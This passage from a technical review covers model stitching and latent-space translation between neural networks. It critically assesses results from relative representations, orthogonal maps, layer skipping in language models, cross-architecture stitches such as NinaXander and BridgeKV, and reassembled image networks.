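Neither learning the anchors nor whitening is enough alone. With cosine similarity, learned anchors performed about as well as random ones. With random anchors, whitening made it easier to find the same image in the other network but often lowered classification accuracy. The combined method uses only 300 anchors, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 kept rising until the support set had roughly 5,000 to 10,000 paired inputs, or 10 to 20% of the training set.

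### Combining several similarity functions

Whitening assumes that the two spaces differ by an affine map. In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) assume that the kind of transformation separating two networks isn't known in advance. They compute four relative representations with the same anchors, using cosine similarity and three distances: Euclidean, Manhattan (the sum of the absolute coordinate differences) and Chebyshev (the largest of them). Unlike cosine similarity, the distances don't change when a space is shifted, but they do change when it is rescaled. Uneven stretching changes all four. A small trainable layer processes each representation, and the receiver takes the sum of the results as input.

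With 1,280 anchors, stitched accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% with cosines alone to 58% with the combination for one vision transformer, and from 79% to 81% for another. The gain was larger for graph networks that sorted the papers in Cora by topic. Their stitched accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which matched their accuracy without stitching.

Cannistraci and colleagues summarise such comparisons with a stitching index, another name for relative accuracy. On Cora the index was 1.00 both for the combination and for Chebyshev distance alone, although Chebyshev distance reached only 12% accuracy. Stitching can hardly lower the accuracy of a receiver that has learned almost nothing, so the index is only informative alongside the accuracy itself.

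The combination can also do worse than one well-chosen function. When RexNet's encoder was stitched to a vision transformer's classifier on CIFAR-100, cosines alone reached 50% accuracy and the combination reached 45%. Another version, which blends the four representations by attention, reached 17%. Retraining only the attention parameters for that pair raised accuracy to 75%, which suggests that the right mixture existed but training on the original encoder hadn't found it. With this retraining, the stitch is no longer zero-shot.

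### Fitting a map to paired examples

When paired inputs are already available, it is simpler to compute the map between the two spaces directly, as Maiorca and colleagues did in 2023. They apply direct matching at the encoder's output. They pad the narrower embedding with zeros, give every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, and fit the map on roughly as many anchors as the embedding has dimensions. The least-squares map and the best orthogonal map can each be computed with a formula, while their affine map needs gradient descent.

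They tested every pairing of six image encoders and of seven text encoders, with linear classifiers trained on ordinary embeddings.

| Task | No stitching | Least squares | Affine | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 85% | 73% | 78% | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 76% | 62% | 68% | 71% |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 89% | 94% | 91% |
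| Question type | 87% | 74% | 82% | 79% |

Maiorca and colleagues infer from the orthogonal map's success that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation or reflection. Another possible explanation is that the orthogonal constraint prevents overfitting. Least squares can choose any matrix, so it fits the anchors at least as well as the orthogonal map does. But when there are about as many anchors as dimensions, it can fit them almost perfectly, errors included, and then do badly on new inputs. The orthogonal constraint is also less strict than it looks, because standardising the coordinates has already removed any shift or stretch along the individual axes.

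In the same experiments, scaling every embedding to length 1 instead of standardising the coordinates lowered the orthogonal map's score by at most 6 points on any task. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the map still reached 68%, compared with 30% for relative representations, so the loss of vector length explains little of the gap between the two methods.

Direct maps can also translate between text and image embeddings. On a set of news articles with photographs, some classifiers trained on the photographs did better when they received translated text embeddings. A receiver can benefit from a sender with better information, as AlexNet did with VGG16's features.

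Translation can work with few known pairs, or none. *Latent Functional Maps* (2024) extends a small set of known pairs to a larger one by comparing the overall shape of the two spaces, then fits an orthogonal map. This improved on fitting the map to the known pairs alone, mainly when there were 50 anchors or fewer. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses no known pairs. Between two models of identical design, it matched 1,024 samples by geometry alone and reached accuracies similar to those of an orthogonal map fitted to all 1,024 true pairs. Shape can therefore be enough to match samples, at least between closely related models. A perfectly symmetrical arrangement would still be ambiguous. For example, three clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle can be matched in six equally good ways.

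### Through relative coordinates and back

A direct map needs both networks' anchor embeddings at once, and every ordered pair of networks needs its own map. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, avoid this by converting the sender's embedding to relative coordinates and then converting those into the receiver's ordinary embedding space. This makes explicit the matrix that relative representations apply implicitly. With $\hat A_f$ and $\hat A_g$ again holding the two networks' anchor embeddings, now centred as well as scaled to length 1, a sender embedding $u$ treated in the same way becomes

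$$v = \hat A_g^{\dagger}\, \hat A_f\, u.$$

The method then restores the typical length and mean of the receiver's latent vectors. Each network contributes only its own anchors, and the receiver can be an ordinary classifier.

Inverting the anchors can magnify small errors when some anchors are almost parallel. Suppose two of the receiver's anchors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.995, 0.1)$. Recovering the second coordinate of $v$ means dividing by 0.1, so an error of 0.01 in the second similarity becomes an error of 0.1 in that coordinate. The researchers therefore start with as many anchors as dimensions and keep only a subset that point in clearly different directions. They repeat this eight times from different random starts and average the results. A few well-spread anchors gave better accuracy than many crowded ones.

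The stitched networks reached 92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% without stitching. The drop was larger for classifying CIFAR-100 images into 20 groups (72% against 88%) or 100 classes (62% against 82%), and for classifying questions by type (73% against 87%). The drop on CIFAR-100 was clearly smaller with direct orthogonal maps than in the 2023 experiments, although those used different encoders and classifiers.

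Maiorca and colleagues translated sentence embeddings from Spanish, French and Japanese encoders into the English encoder's space, and the results had an average cosine of 0.97 with the correct English embeddings. This is less impressive than it looks, because the embeddings of different English sentences had an average cosine of 0.93 with each other. Using the same average vector for every sentence would therefore score about $\sqrt{0.93} \approx 0.96$.

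### The 2026 account and its limits

In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca describes all these methods as using a correspondence, a set of items known to mean the same thing in two spaces. "Parallel" methods, such as relative representations, use each network's side of the correspondence separately to produce shared coordinates. "Coupled" methods, such as an orthogonal fit, use both sides together to produce embeddings that work with the receiving network as it is. Inverse relative projection is modular like the parallel methods and can reuse existing classifiers like the coupled ones, but it loses some accuracy.

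Maiorca's central hypothesis is that networks trained on related data with sufficiently general objectives develop similar geometry, which a suitable correspondence reveals. Maiorca presents this as an empirical regularity, without a theorem for when it holds or a way to predict whether a given pair of models will align. Maiorca also expects alignment to fail between models with nothing in common, but doesn't test this in any chapter of the thesis. This is a serious gap, because if a method also aligned unrelated models, its success would not be evidence of shared meaning.

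Maiorca accepts Smith and colleagues' argument that successful stitching doesn't imply similar representations. But Maiorca replies that task performance is misleading mainly when the stitch is directly optimised for it, and that most of the thesis's evidence comes from zero-shot stitches or from measures of structure.

### Can well-separated classes make these maps easy?

A closed-form map is fitted without the task loss, so it can't search for strange activations that happen to produce the correct label. But it can still succeed when the two networks hold different information. In the animal-or-vehicle example, the least-squares map from network F to network G sends both animals to $(1, 0)$ and both vehicles to $(-1, 0)$, while an orthogonal fit can leave F's vectors as they are. G's later layers classify all four pictures correctly with either map. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the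 same weakness in trained networks, where direct matching successfully connected a sender that relied on a coloured pixel to a receiver that didn't.

The cluster argument for trained stitches also applies to least squares, because the anchors match each cluster in one space to a cluster in the other. An orthogonal map has less freedom because it must preserve the distances between cluster centres. But with two equally common classes, once the data is centred, the map only has to rotate the line between the two centres into place, so sentiment classification is a weak test even for orthogonal maps.

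Svendsen and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that a stitch can classify well while preserving little about which image it received. They used an image's relative representation from ViT-small or ViT-base to search for the same image among the other network's representations, and measured how highly it ranked. With random anchors and cosines, the mean reciprocal rank was only 0.016, yet stitches between the two encoders had F1 scores of 75 and 82 on the 20 groups. With learned anchors and whitening, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.396 and the F1 scores were 88 and 92. Rank scores and F1 scores aren't comparable, because retrieval gets harder as more images are searched.

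This explanation is less plausible for other tests. Svendsen and colleagues used learned anchors and whitening to match individual sentences across four small language models, a task with no classes to exploit. Their method ranked the correct sentence first 82 to 96% of the time, compared with at most 10% for random anchors and cosine similarity. The sentences came from templates, so varied natural text might be harder to match.

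Reconstructing an image also requires detail that its class label leaves out. Maiorca and colleagues trained pairs of image autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, and fitted maps between their 500-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 anchors. On CIFAR-100, the reconstruction error was 0.40 without a map, 0.06 with an orthogonal map and 0.05 with an affine one. These maps must have carried information about individual images, though the two networks in each pair had the same design and training data.

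For classifiers, a more direct test would be to fit the map on anchors from some classes and check whether the stitched network recognises the others. A map that only aligns the centres of the known classes is unlikely to put a new class where the receiver represents it.

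## Stitching language models through the residual stream

The translation methods in the previous section were mostly applied to an encoder's final output. Transformers can also be cut in the middle, because all their layers update the same running vector at each token, called the residual stream.

### One vector for every layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out what each layer does to the stream $h_l$. The attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, takes in a normalised copy of the stream and adds its result $a_l$ to it. The MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, then does the same with its own result $m_l$:

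$$\hat h_l = h_l + \underbrace{\text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))}_{a_l}, \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \underbrace{\text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))}_{m_l}.$$

Over $L$ layers this adds up to

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}(a_l + m_l),$$

where $h_0$ holds the token embeddings. The model computes its output probabilities from $h_L$.

All layers of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream in the same space. If layer 5 marks verbs along some direction, layer 20 can read the mark along the same direction, unless a layer in between has erased it. The layers of one model therefore partly share coordinates, and one can try to join any two of them without a stitching layer.

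Separately trained models don't share coordinates, so a stitch between them still needs a map from one model's coordinates to the other's. With the RMS normalisation common in recent models, one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave every output unchanged.

### Skipping, repeating and swapping layers

Skipping a layer or repeating a block of layers stitches a model to itself, with the identity as the stitching layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) found that skipping early layers was catastrophic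 but skipping middle ones was not, and concluded that the middle layers share a representation space.

Skipping layers is weak evidence for that conclusion, because removing a layer that adds little to the stream would do little harm even if the conclusion were false. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layers' contributions shrink sharply relative to the stream around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, although second-half layers were about as important for the final prediction as earlier ones. The second-half layers seem to refine the prediction largely independently of each other.

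Swapping two neighbouring layers is a better test. Suppose the layers add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to a residual stream $x$. The table shows the result with the layers in their normal order, with the layers swapped, and with the second layer replaced by a copy of the first.

| Arrangement | Result | If neither layer responds much to what comes before it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$ | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ |
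| Swapped | $x + f_2(x) + f_1(x + f_2(x))$ | $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$ |
| Second replaced | $x + f_1(x) + f_1(x + f_1(x))$ | $x + 2f_1(x)$ |

Swapping tests whether each layer can work at the other's depth. Replacement also requires the two layers to compute nearly the same thing.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared the two tests by measuring how much each change shifted the model's next-token probabilities, as Kullback–Leibler divergence. The tests agreed in GPT-2 medium. Replacement changed the predictions least among layers 4 to 8, with an average divergence of 0.036 for layers 4 and 5, compared with 2.60 for layers 0 and 1.

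The tests disagreed in Qwen3-8B, so layers can evidently share coordinates without computing the same function. Removing layers chosen by the swap test was several times safer than removing layers chosen by the replacement test. CKA was also a poor guide. Removing the one layer it selected raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the swap test's choice. In Llama-3.1-8B, the swap and replacement tests led to equally good removals.

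Hernandez and colleagues' study of ResNets did not test what happens when a block is repeated or skipped without a stitching layer. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tried both on every contiguous block of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using multiple-choice questions from six subjects. Accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a block that spanned layer 6. Skipping became roughly harmless only after layer 25, but repeating layers 18 to 22 raised accuracy.

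This resembles the pattern in image networks, where late layers could feed early ones more easily than the reverse. But a 36-layer model has 666 contiguous blocks, and picking the best one after seeing the results exaggerates its benefit. The boundary at layer 6 is stronger evidence, because the next-token predictions implied by the layers also change sharply there.

### Affine maps in place of layers

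When someone removes layer $l$, the next layer receives $h_l$ instead of $h_{l+1}$. Bahri, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-LLM*, approximate the missing contribution with an affine map:

$$\hat h_{l+1} = h_l + h_l A + b.$$

They fit $A$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. This is direct matching within a single model. They removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models, using six rules to choose which ones, and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks. The affine maps helped in 22 of the 24 cases.

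How much the maps helped depended on which layers were removed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.0% with all its layers. Under one rule for choosing which layers to remove, its accuracy fell to 43.3%, and the maps restored it to 59.1%. Under the best rule, accuracy fell only to 61.2%, and the maps added one point. In the worst case, with Vicuna-7B, the maps lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.9%.

*ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev and Ali, 2025) replaces several consecutive layers with a single linear map, removing up to 25% of a model while keeping about 90% of its performance. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) finds that individual MLPs in the middle layers are close to linear, which offers a partial explanation. These results make affine stitches between language models harder to interpret, because a stitch may succeed partly by performing some of the computation of several layers, not only by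 aligning two representations.

### Small and large models of one family

Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of one Qwen model to every layer of a deeper one trained independently. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. They concluded that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. However, a good linear match between activations doesn't show that the computations are the same.

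Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to choose its partner in the larger one. SVCCA first keeps only the directions in which each layer's activations vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of each layer's activations such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across tokens. It repeats this with new pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Two layers that hold the same features in different linear mixtures score 1. This score suits an affine stitch, but using it to choose layers meant that the experiment tested the pairs most likely to work.

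The partners were at similar relative depths in Gemma-2 (77% and 79%) but not in Pythia (50% and 33%). For each pair, Chen and colleagues trained a map up, $T_\uparrow$, and a map down, $T_\downarrow$, at the same time. If $a$ and $b$ are the two models' activations for the same token, the loss is

$$\|T_\uparrow(a) - b\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(b) - a\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)) - a\|^2 + \|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)) - b\|^2.$$

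The first two terms measure direct matching in each direction, and the last two penalise any change after a round trip. The training text was 180,000 samples of web pages. The table gives cross-entropy on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small → large | Large → small | Small → large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
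| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, which is fair for GPT-2 but overstates the result for Gemma. A penalty of 0.92 means that the stitched model gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only 40% of the probability that the intact 9B model gives it.

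They say the gap arises because the smaller model limits the stitched one. This explanation fits the small-to-large GPT-2 stitch, which performs almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone, but it doesn't fit Gemma. The 2B model's own later layers reach a loss of 2.52 from the same activations that give 3.28 in the 9B model. The activations therefore contained enough information for the lower loss, and the round trip back to the 2B model shows that the map up preserved it. The 9B model's later layers couldn't use it well in that form.

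The difference in width isn't the main cause of the small-to-large penalty either. GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 numbers and GPT-2 medium has one of 1,024, so a map from small to medium can reach only a 768-dimensional slice of the larger stream. Mapping the large model's activations into the small model's stream and back ends in the same slice, yet the penalty is only 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma. The width limit can therefore explain at most about an eighth of GPT-2's small-to-large penalty and a third of Gemma's. The rest comes from what the small model's activations contain or how they encode it. Even so, the maps transferred some probes, steering vectors and sparse features between models.

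### NinaXander: a recurrent model and a transformer

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, joined two models with different architectures, the recurrent model RWKV-4-Raven-7B, which summarises earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. They chose a favourable pair, because both models have 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer, and both were trained on the same collection of text before instruction training.

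Instead of mapping one stream directly to the other, they gave each model an encoder into a shared space and a decoder out of it. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the two models' standardised activations for the same token, $z_A$ and $z_B$ their encoded versions, $D_A$ and $D_B$ the decoders, and $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ random noise. The training loss, where $m$ stands for each model in turn, is

$$\|z_A - z_B\|^2 + \sum_{m \in \{A,\, B\}} \|x_m - D_m(z_m + \xi_m)\|^2.$$

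The encoders could make the first term zero by giving every token the same vector. The noise discourages this because it obscures small differences between tokens, which the decoders then can't recover. Stitching from A to B means applying A's encoder and then B's decoder, a combination the loss never trains directly. A single set of encoders and decoders serves all 32 layers in both directions.

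The table shows accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most of which have four options. Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. In the affine columns, an affine map fitted by direct matching replaces the shared space. In the "stopped early" column, Pythia's own output layer makes the prediction straight after the cut.

| Layers before the cut | Pythia → RWKV | Same, affine | Pythia stopped early | RWKV → Pythia | Same, affine |
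|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.2% | 60.2% | 26.8% | 59.6% | 41.9% |
| 9 | 57.3% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 59.0% | 43.1% |
| 17 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 40.6% | 48.6% | 34.8% |
| 25 | 59.6% | 59.2% | 57.5% | 47.0% | 39.4% |

Every stitch with the shared space was much more accurate than guessing, but none matched Pythia alone. The cut after 25 layers is weak evidence about RWKV, because Pythia's activations gave nearly the same accuracy without RWKV's last seven layers. The cut after five layers is also an easy case, because Pythia has done little processing by then and the connection may mainly need to pass on which token is at each position. The middle cuts are the most informative, as in image networks, and there Pythia's activations gave clearly higher accuracy with RWKV's later layers than without them.

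An affine map from Pythia to RWKV did about as well as the nonlinear connection. From RWKV to Pythia, the affine map scored 8 to 18 points lower than the nonlinear connection on these questions. It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from nonlinearity, because the two connections also had different training objectives and data.

The results were much worse on ordinary prose. On Wikipedia text, RWKV alone had a perplexity of 11.3 and Pythia alone 16.2. With the cut after five layers, perplexity was 45.0 from Pythia to RWKV and 93.9 from RWKV to Pythia. The connection was trained only on short instructions and answers, which probably explains part of the increase. An affine map fitted to Wikipedia text lowered perplexity from Pythia to RWKV to 21.7, still nearly twice that of RWKV alone.

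The encoders and decoders have 268.5 million parameters, 1.9% of the two models' combined total, and Kotama and colleagues trained them on four graphics processors. Running five layers of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV cuts the memory Pythia needs for stored attention data by 84.4%. But RWKV alone needs no such memory and is about as accurate.

### BridgeKV: translating stored keys and values

At every attention layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for each token from the normalised residual stream. The layer compares later tokens with these keys to calculate how much weight to give each value. The model caches the keys and values so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for every new token.

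Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeKV*, let a large model process the prompt, translate its cache, and have a small model of the same family write the answer. Unlike the stitches above, this connects the models at every layer of the small one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 128 numbers per attention head, while Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and 64 numbers per head. For each layer of the small model, the connection blends three neighbouring layers of the large one at about the same relative depth. If $\bar z$ is the normalised blend, the translated key or value is

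$$P\bar z + b + \alpha D\,\sigma(U\bar z),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The linear part $P\bar z + b$ starts from a least-squares fit to the small model's own cache. The nonlinear correction starts almost at zero, with $\alpha = 0.001$, and grows during training.

Behnam and colleagues compared several designs for the connection from the 8B model to the 1B model on NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A linear connection scored 64.38, a multilayer one 64.83, and a linear one with a nonlinear correction 66.99. Another nonlinear design, with a narrow bottleneck, scored 63.37, below the linear connection, so how the nonlinearity was arranged mattered more than whether there was one. The paper says that linear maps "degrade sharply", but the 2.6-point gap between the linear connection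 and the corrected one is modest.

The training objective also mattered. With a 3B model feeding a 1B model, training the connection on the task alone gave a score of at most 27.8. Training it first to match the small model's own cache raised the score to 65.4. The full method also trains the connection to make the small model's predictions follow the large model's, so it is partly meant to improve the small model.

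The small model did better with the translated cache than with its own in all 30 combinations of models and datasets, by between 0.2% and 8.4%. The small models used for comparison were fine-tuned with as many trainable parameters, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the improvement. It could still come partly from what the connection learned about the task. Passing the small model's own cache through the same kind of connection would show how much the large model contributes.

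Training the connection took 0.8 to 12.7 hours on a single graphics processor in the 16 cases with reported training times. Generating a 256-token answer took 2.96 seconds with the connection, compared with 2.80 seconds for the 1B model alone and 8.83 seconds for the 8B model.

### Tokenizers, positions and outsized activations

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different model families often use different tokenizers. If one model splits a word into three tokens and another into two, there is no obvious way to pair their activation vectors. All the stitches between language models in this section avoid this problem by joining models that share a tokenizer. Stitching depends on pairing the tokens correctly. When Kotama and colleagues paired them at random, the correlation between the two encoded versions fell from 0.90 to 0.

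**Positions.** Image networks keep position in the layout of their grid, but a transformer has to add information about word order. Many models use rotary encoding, which turns each key by an angle that grows with its position. If two models turn their keys at different rates, no single map can translate the keys at every position. BridgeKV undoes the large model's rotation before translating a key, then applies the small model's rotation:

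$$\tilde k_t = R^{\text{small}}_t\, G\big((R^{\text{large}}_t)^{\top} k_t\big).$$

Here $k_t$ is the large model's key at position $t$, $R_t$ is a model's rotation at that position, and $G$ is the connection. Stitches in the residual stream avoid this problem because the models apply the rotation inside attention and never directly to the stream.

**Outsized activations.** In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream take values hundreds of times larger than the rest, often at special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. These dimensions can dominate a squared error. Suppose one of 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 300 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. A map that predicts only the large dimension explains 96% of the total variance but none of the variance in the other 4,095 dimensions.

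Chen and colleagues leave special tokens out of training, and Kotama and colleagues put every dimension on the same scale. Without this rescaling, linear maps between almost any layer of RWKV and any layer of Pythia explained 62 to 94% of the variance, and layers at the same depth were rarely the best match. With rescaling, affine maps between layers at the same depth explained only about half of the variance on new text. The 62 to 94% figures are also inflated because they were measured on the same data used to fit the maps.

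### What next-token prediction demands

GPT-2 assigns a probability to each of 50,257 possible next tokens, and the right probabilities depend on all the preceding text. An affine map on a stream of 768 numbers can send at most 769 clusters of activations to arbitrary targets, which is enough for ten image classes but far too few for this task. Compared with high accuracy on ten classes, a low penalty on varied text is therefore much better evidence that the sender's activations carry detailed information in a form the receiver can use.

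The advantage depends on what the experimenter measures. The Pythia-to-RWKV stitch matched RWKV on four-option questions, which are a coarse task, but had four times RWKV's perplexity on Wikipedia text. The position of the cut also matters. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of a model have almost no effect on the predictions for later tokens. A stitch near the output therefore mostly tests whether the receiver can finish predicting the next token, while a stitch in the middle must also carry information used to predict later tokens.

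Some of the success could still come from simple information, such as the identity of each token, because the receiver's remaining attention layers could rebuild some of the context from it. Fitting the same kind of map to the sender's token embeddings would give a baseline for how well stitching works with token identity alone.

An average over all tokens can also hide large increases in loss on a few of them. If a missing feature matters for one token in a thousand and raises the loss there by 2, the average rises by only 0.002. Kotama and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and Xin that shows a related problem. A linear map between small Pythia models explained 88% of the variance in the receiver's activations, but replacing those activations with the translated ones made the receiver worse at multi-step reasoning tasks.

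## Networks assembled from parts of other networks

BridgeKV joined a large language model to a small one to save computing time, not to compare their representations. Engineers who stitch image networks usually have a similar aim. Developers tend to release a model in a few sizes, and a device may need something in between. Training every intermediate size from scratch takes a lot of computing, and public collections already hold thousands of trained networks with parts worth reusing. A working assembly looks like evidence that its parts have compatible representations, and the strength of that evidence depends largely on how much of the network the engineers retrained.

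### Deep Model Reassembly

In *Deep Model Reassembly*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built networks from parts of 30 trained networks with 21 different architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. As a first test, they joined the early half of a ResNet-50 trained on wildlife photographs to the late half of one trained on ImageNet. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the hybrid reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.6% and 84.7% for the two originals.

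1. **Cut.** A program divides each network into four consecutive blocks, none larger than 30% of the network.
2. **Group.** It sorts the blocks into four groups of similar ones. If $X$ and $X'$ are the activations that enter blocks $B$ and $B'$ when both networks process the same images, the similarity of the blocks is $\text{CKA}(X, X') + \text{CKA}(B(X), B'(X'))$. The program alternates between moving the cuts and regrouping the blocks, and keeps the best of 200 runs.
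3. **Choose.** A new network takes one block from each group and one for each position, within a limit on parameters and arithmetic operations. For each limit, the researchers drew 500 random candidates and picked one with a score that needs no training.
4. **Train.** Stitching layers join blocks of different sizes. The researchers then trained either these layers and the final classifier, or the whole network.

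The score in the third step turns each image's features into a binary code by recording their signs. It is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix $K$ that counts how many places agree between each pair of codes. For two images whose codes have $n$ places and differ in $d$ of them,

$$\det K = \det\begin{pmatrix} n & n-d \\ n-d & n \end{pmatrix} = d\,(2n - d),$$

which is zero when the codes are identical and grows as they diverge. The score rewards networks that keep images distinguishable. It doesn't test whether a block can use the features it receives in the way it did in its original network.

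The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Parameters | Blocks frozen, 100 epochs | All weights trained, 100 epochs | All weights trained, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 41.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| 24.9 million | 60.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| 40.4 million | 72.0% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 80.7 million | 78.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |

The abstract describes the 78.6% as "without fine-tuning", but the stitching layers and classifier had trained for 100 epochs. The result is still impressive for frozen blocks from different architectures. The smallest network, however, gained almost 36 points when its blocks were also trained, so either the blocks were far from interchangeable or the stitching layers were too weak to connect them.

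In one of two comparisons with mismatched blocks, Yang and colleagues replaced the last two stages of a ResNet-50 with a block from another network and trained the result for 20 epochs with the blocks frozen. Accuracy was at least 70% when the new block came from the same stage, and the position of the block affected accuracy substantially. But blocks from other stages are also built for grids of a different size, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of what the features represent.

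In the other comparison, they cut the networks at random and combined the blocks ignoring their original order. The frozen network reached 70.5%, compared with 72.0% with the similarity groups. Much of the success evidently didn't depend on the grouping, although the search may have helped both versions avoid the worst combinations.

### Stitchable Neural Networks

Yang and colleagues produced one network for each size limit, whereas Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023), in *Stitchable Neural Networks*, trained a whole range of sizes at once. Their main experiment used three vision transformers from the same family, DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, each with 12 blocks and already trained on ImageNet. They joined only neighbouring sizes, always with the smaller model as the sender. Nearby pairs of blocks shared a stitching layer. The method gave 71 networks, including the three originals.

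They initialised the stitching layers by least squares on 100 images. At each training step, the program drew one of the 71 networks at random, ran a batch of images through it, and updated all of that network's weights, including those from the original models. The networks also learned to imitate a stronger teacher network. Training took 50 epochs, or about 0.7 per network, so each network relied heavily on the updates its shared weights received when other networks were trained.

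Training 71 networks separately for 300 epochs each would take 21,300 epochs. Training the three originals and then the stitched family takes 950, about 22 times fewer. The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet.

| Blocks from Ti / S / B | Trained individually, 300 epochs | Stitched family |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| 9 / 3 / 0 | 75.9% | 72.6% |
| 6 / 6 / 0 | 78.2% | 76.5% |
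| 3 / 9 / 0 | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| 0 / 12 / 0 | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 0 / 9 / 3 | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| 0 / 6 / 6 | Training failed | 81.5% |
| 0 / 3 / 9 | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| 0 / 0 / 12 | 81.8% | 81.9% |

Stitching performed worse than individual training for hybrids of the two smaller models and better for hybrids of the two larger ones. It did better there because the hybrids were hard to train from scratch. The teacher and the extra training probably don't explain the advantage, since DeiT-B itself gained only 0.1 points from them.

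This works well as engineering, but it is weak evidence of compatibility because all the weights could adapt. When Pan and colleagues trained only the stitching layers, the results were promising for some combinations but not others. Using the least-squares maps alone gave similarly uneven results. Pan and colleagues also tried starting from untrained models, but training failed within ten epochs. That result shows how much pretraining helps, but it doesn't test compatibility, because one hybrid also failed when trained individually from scratch.

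### Successors that choose where to stitch

Pan and colleagues chose the joins by fixed rules, and *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023) kept those rules when adapting stitched families to new tasks. More recent systems choose joins by measuring similarity. *ReStNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) computes CKA for every pair of layers in two models and joins the most similar pair that fits the size limit. It puts the larger model first, whereas Pan and colleagues put the smaller one first, and it trains only the stitching layer.

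Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, compare predictions. They attach a linear probe to every block of each model, and write $P^f_i$ for the class probabilities from the probe after block $i$ of model $f$. Let $\Theta(P, Q)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of predictions, averaged over images. The score for joining block $i$ of the sender $f$ to the receiver $g$ after its block $j$ is

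$$\Gamma(i, j) = \frac{\Theta(P^f_i,\, P^g_j)}{\Theta(P^g_j,\, P^g_{j+1})}.$$

The score's numerator measures how much the two models' predictions differ at the cut. The denominator measures how much the receiver's next block changes the receiver's predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that the block can compensate for a mismatch. The method picks joins with low scores at each level of compute, then fine-tunes the networks for 50 epochs. The researchers write in one place that only the stitching layers need fine-tuning, but the settings they adopt from Pan and colleagues update every weight.

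The chosen networks were up to 1.21 points more accurate on ImageNet than Pan and colleagues' networks that used the same amount of computation. For Swin transformers, the area under the curve of accuracy against computation rose from 0.835 to 0.895. It rose only to 0.842 when both methods had to join the same models, so most of the gain came from joining the smallest Swin directly to the largest, which the older rules forbid.

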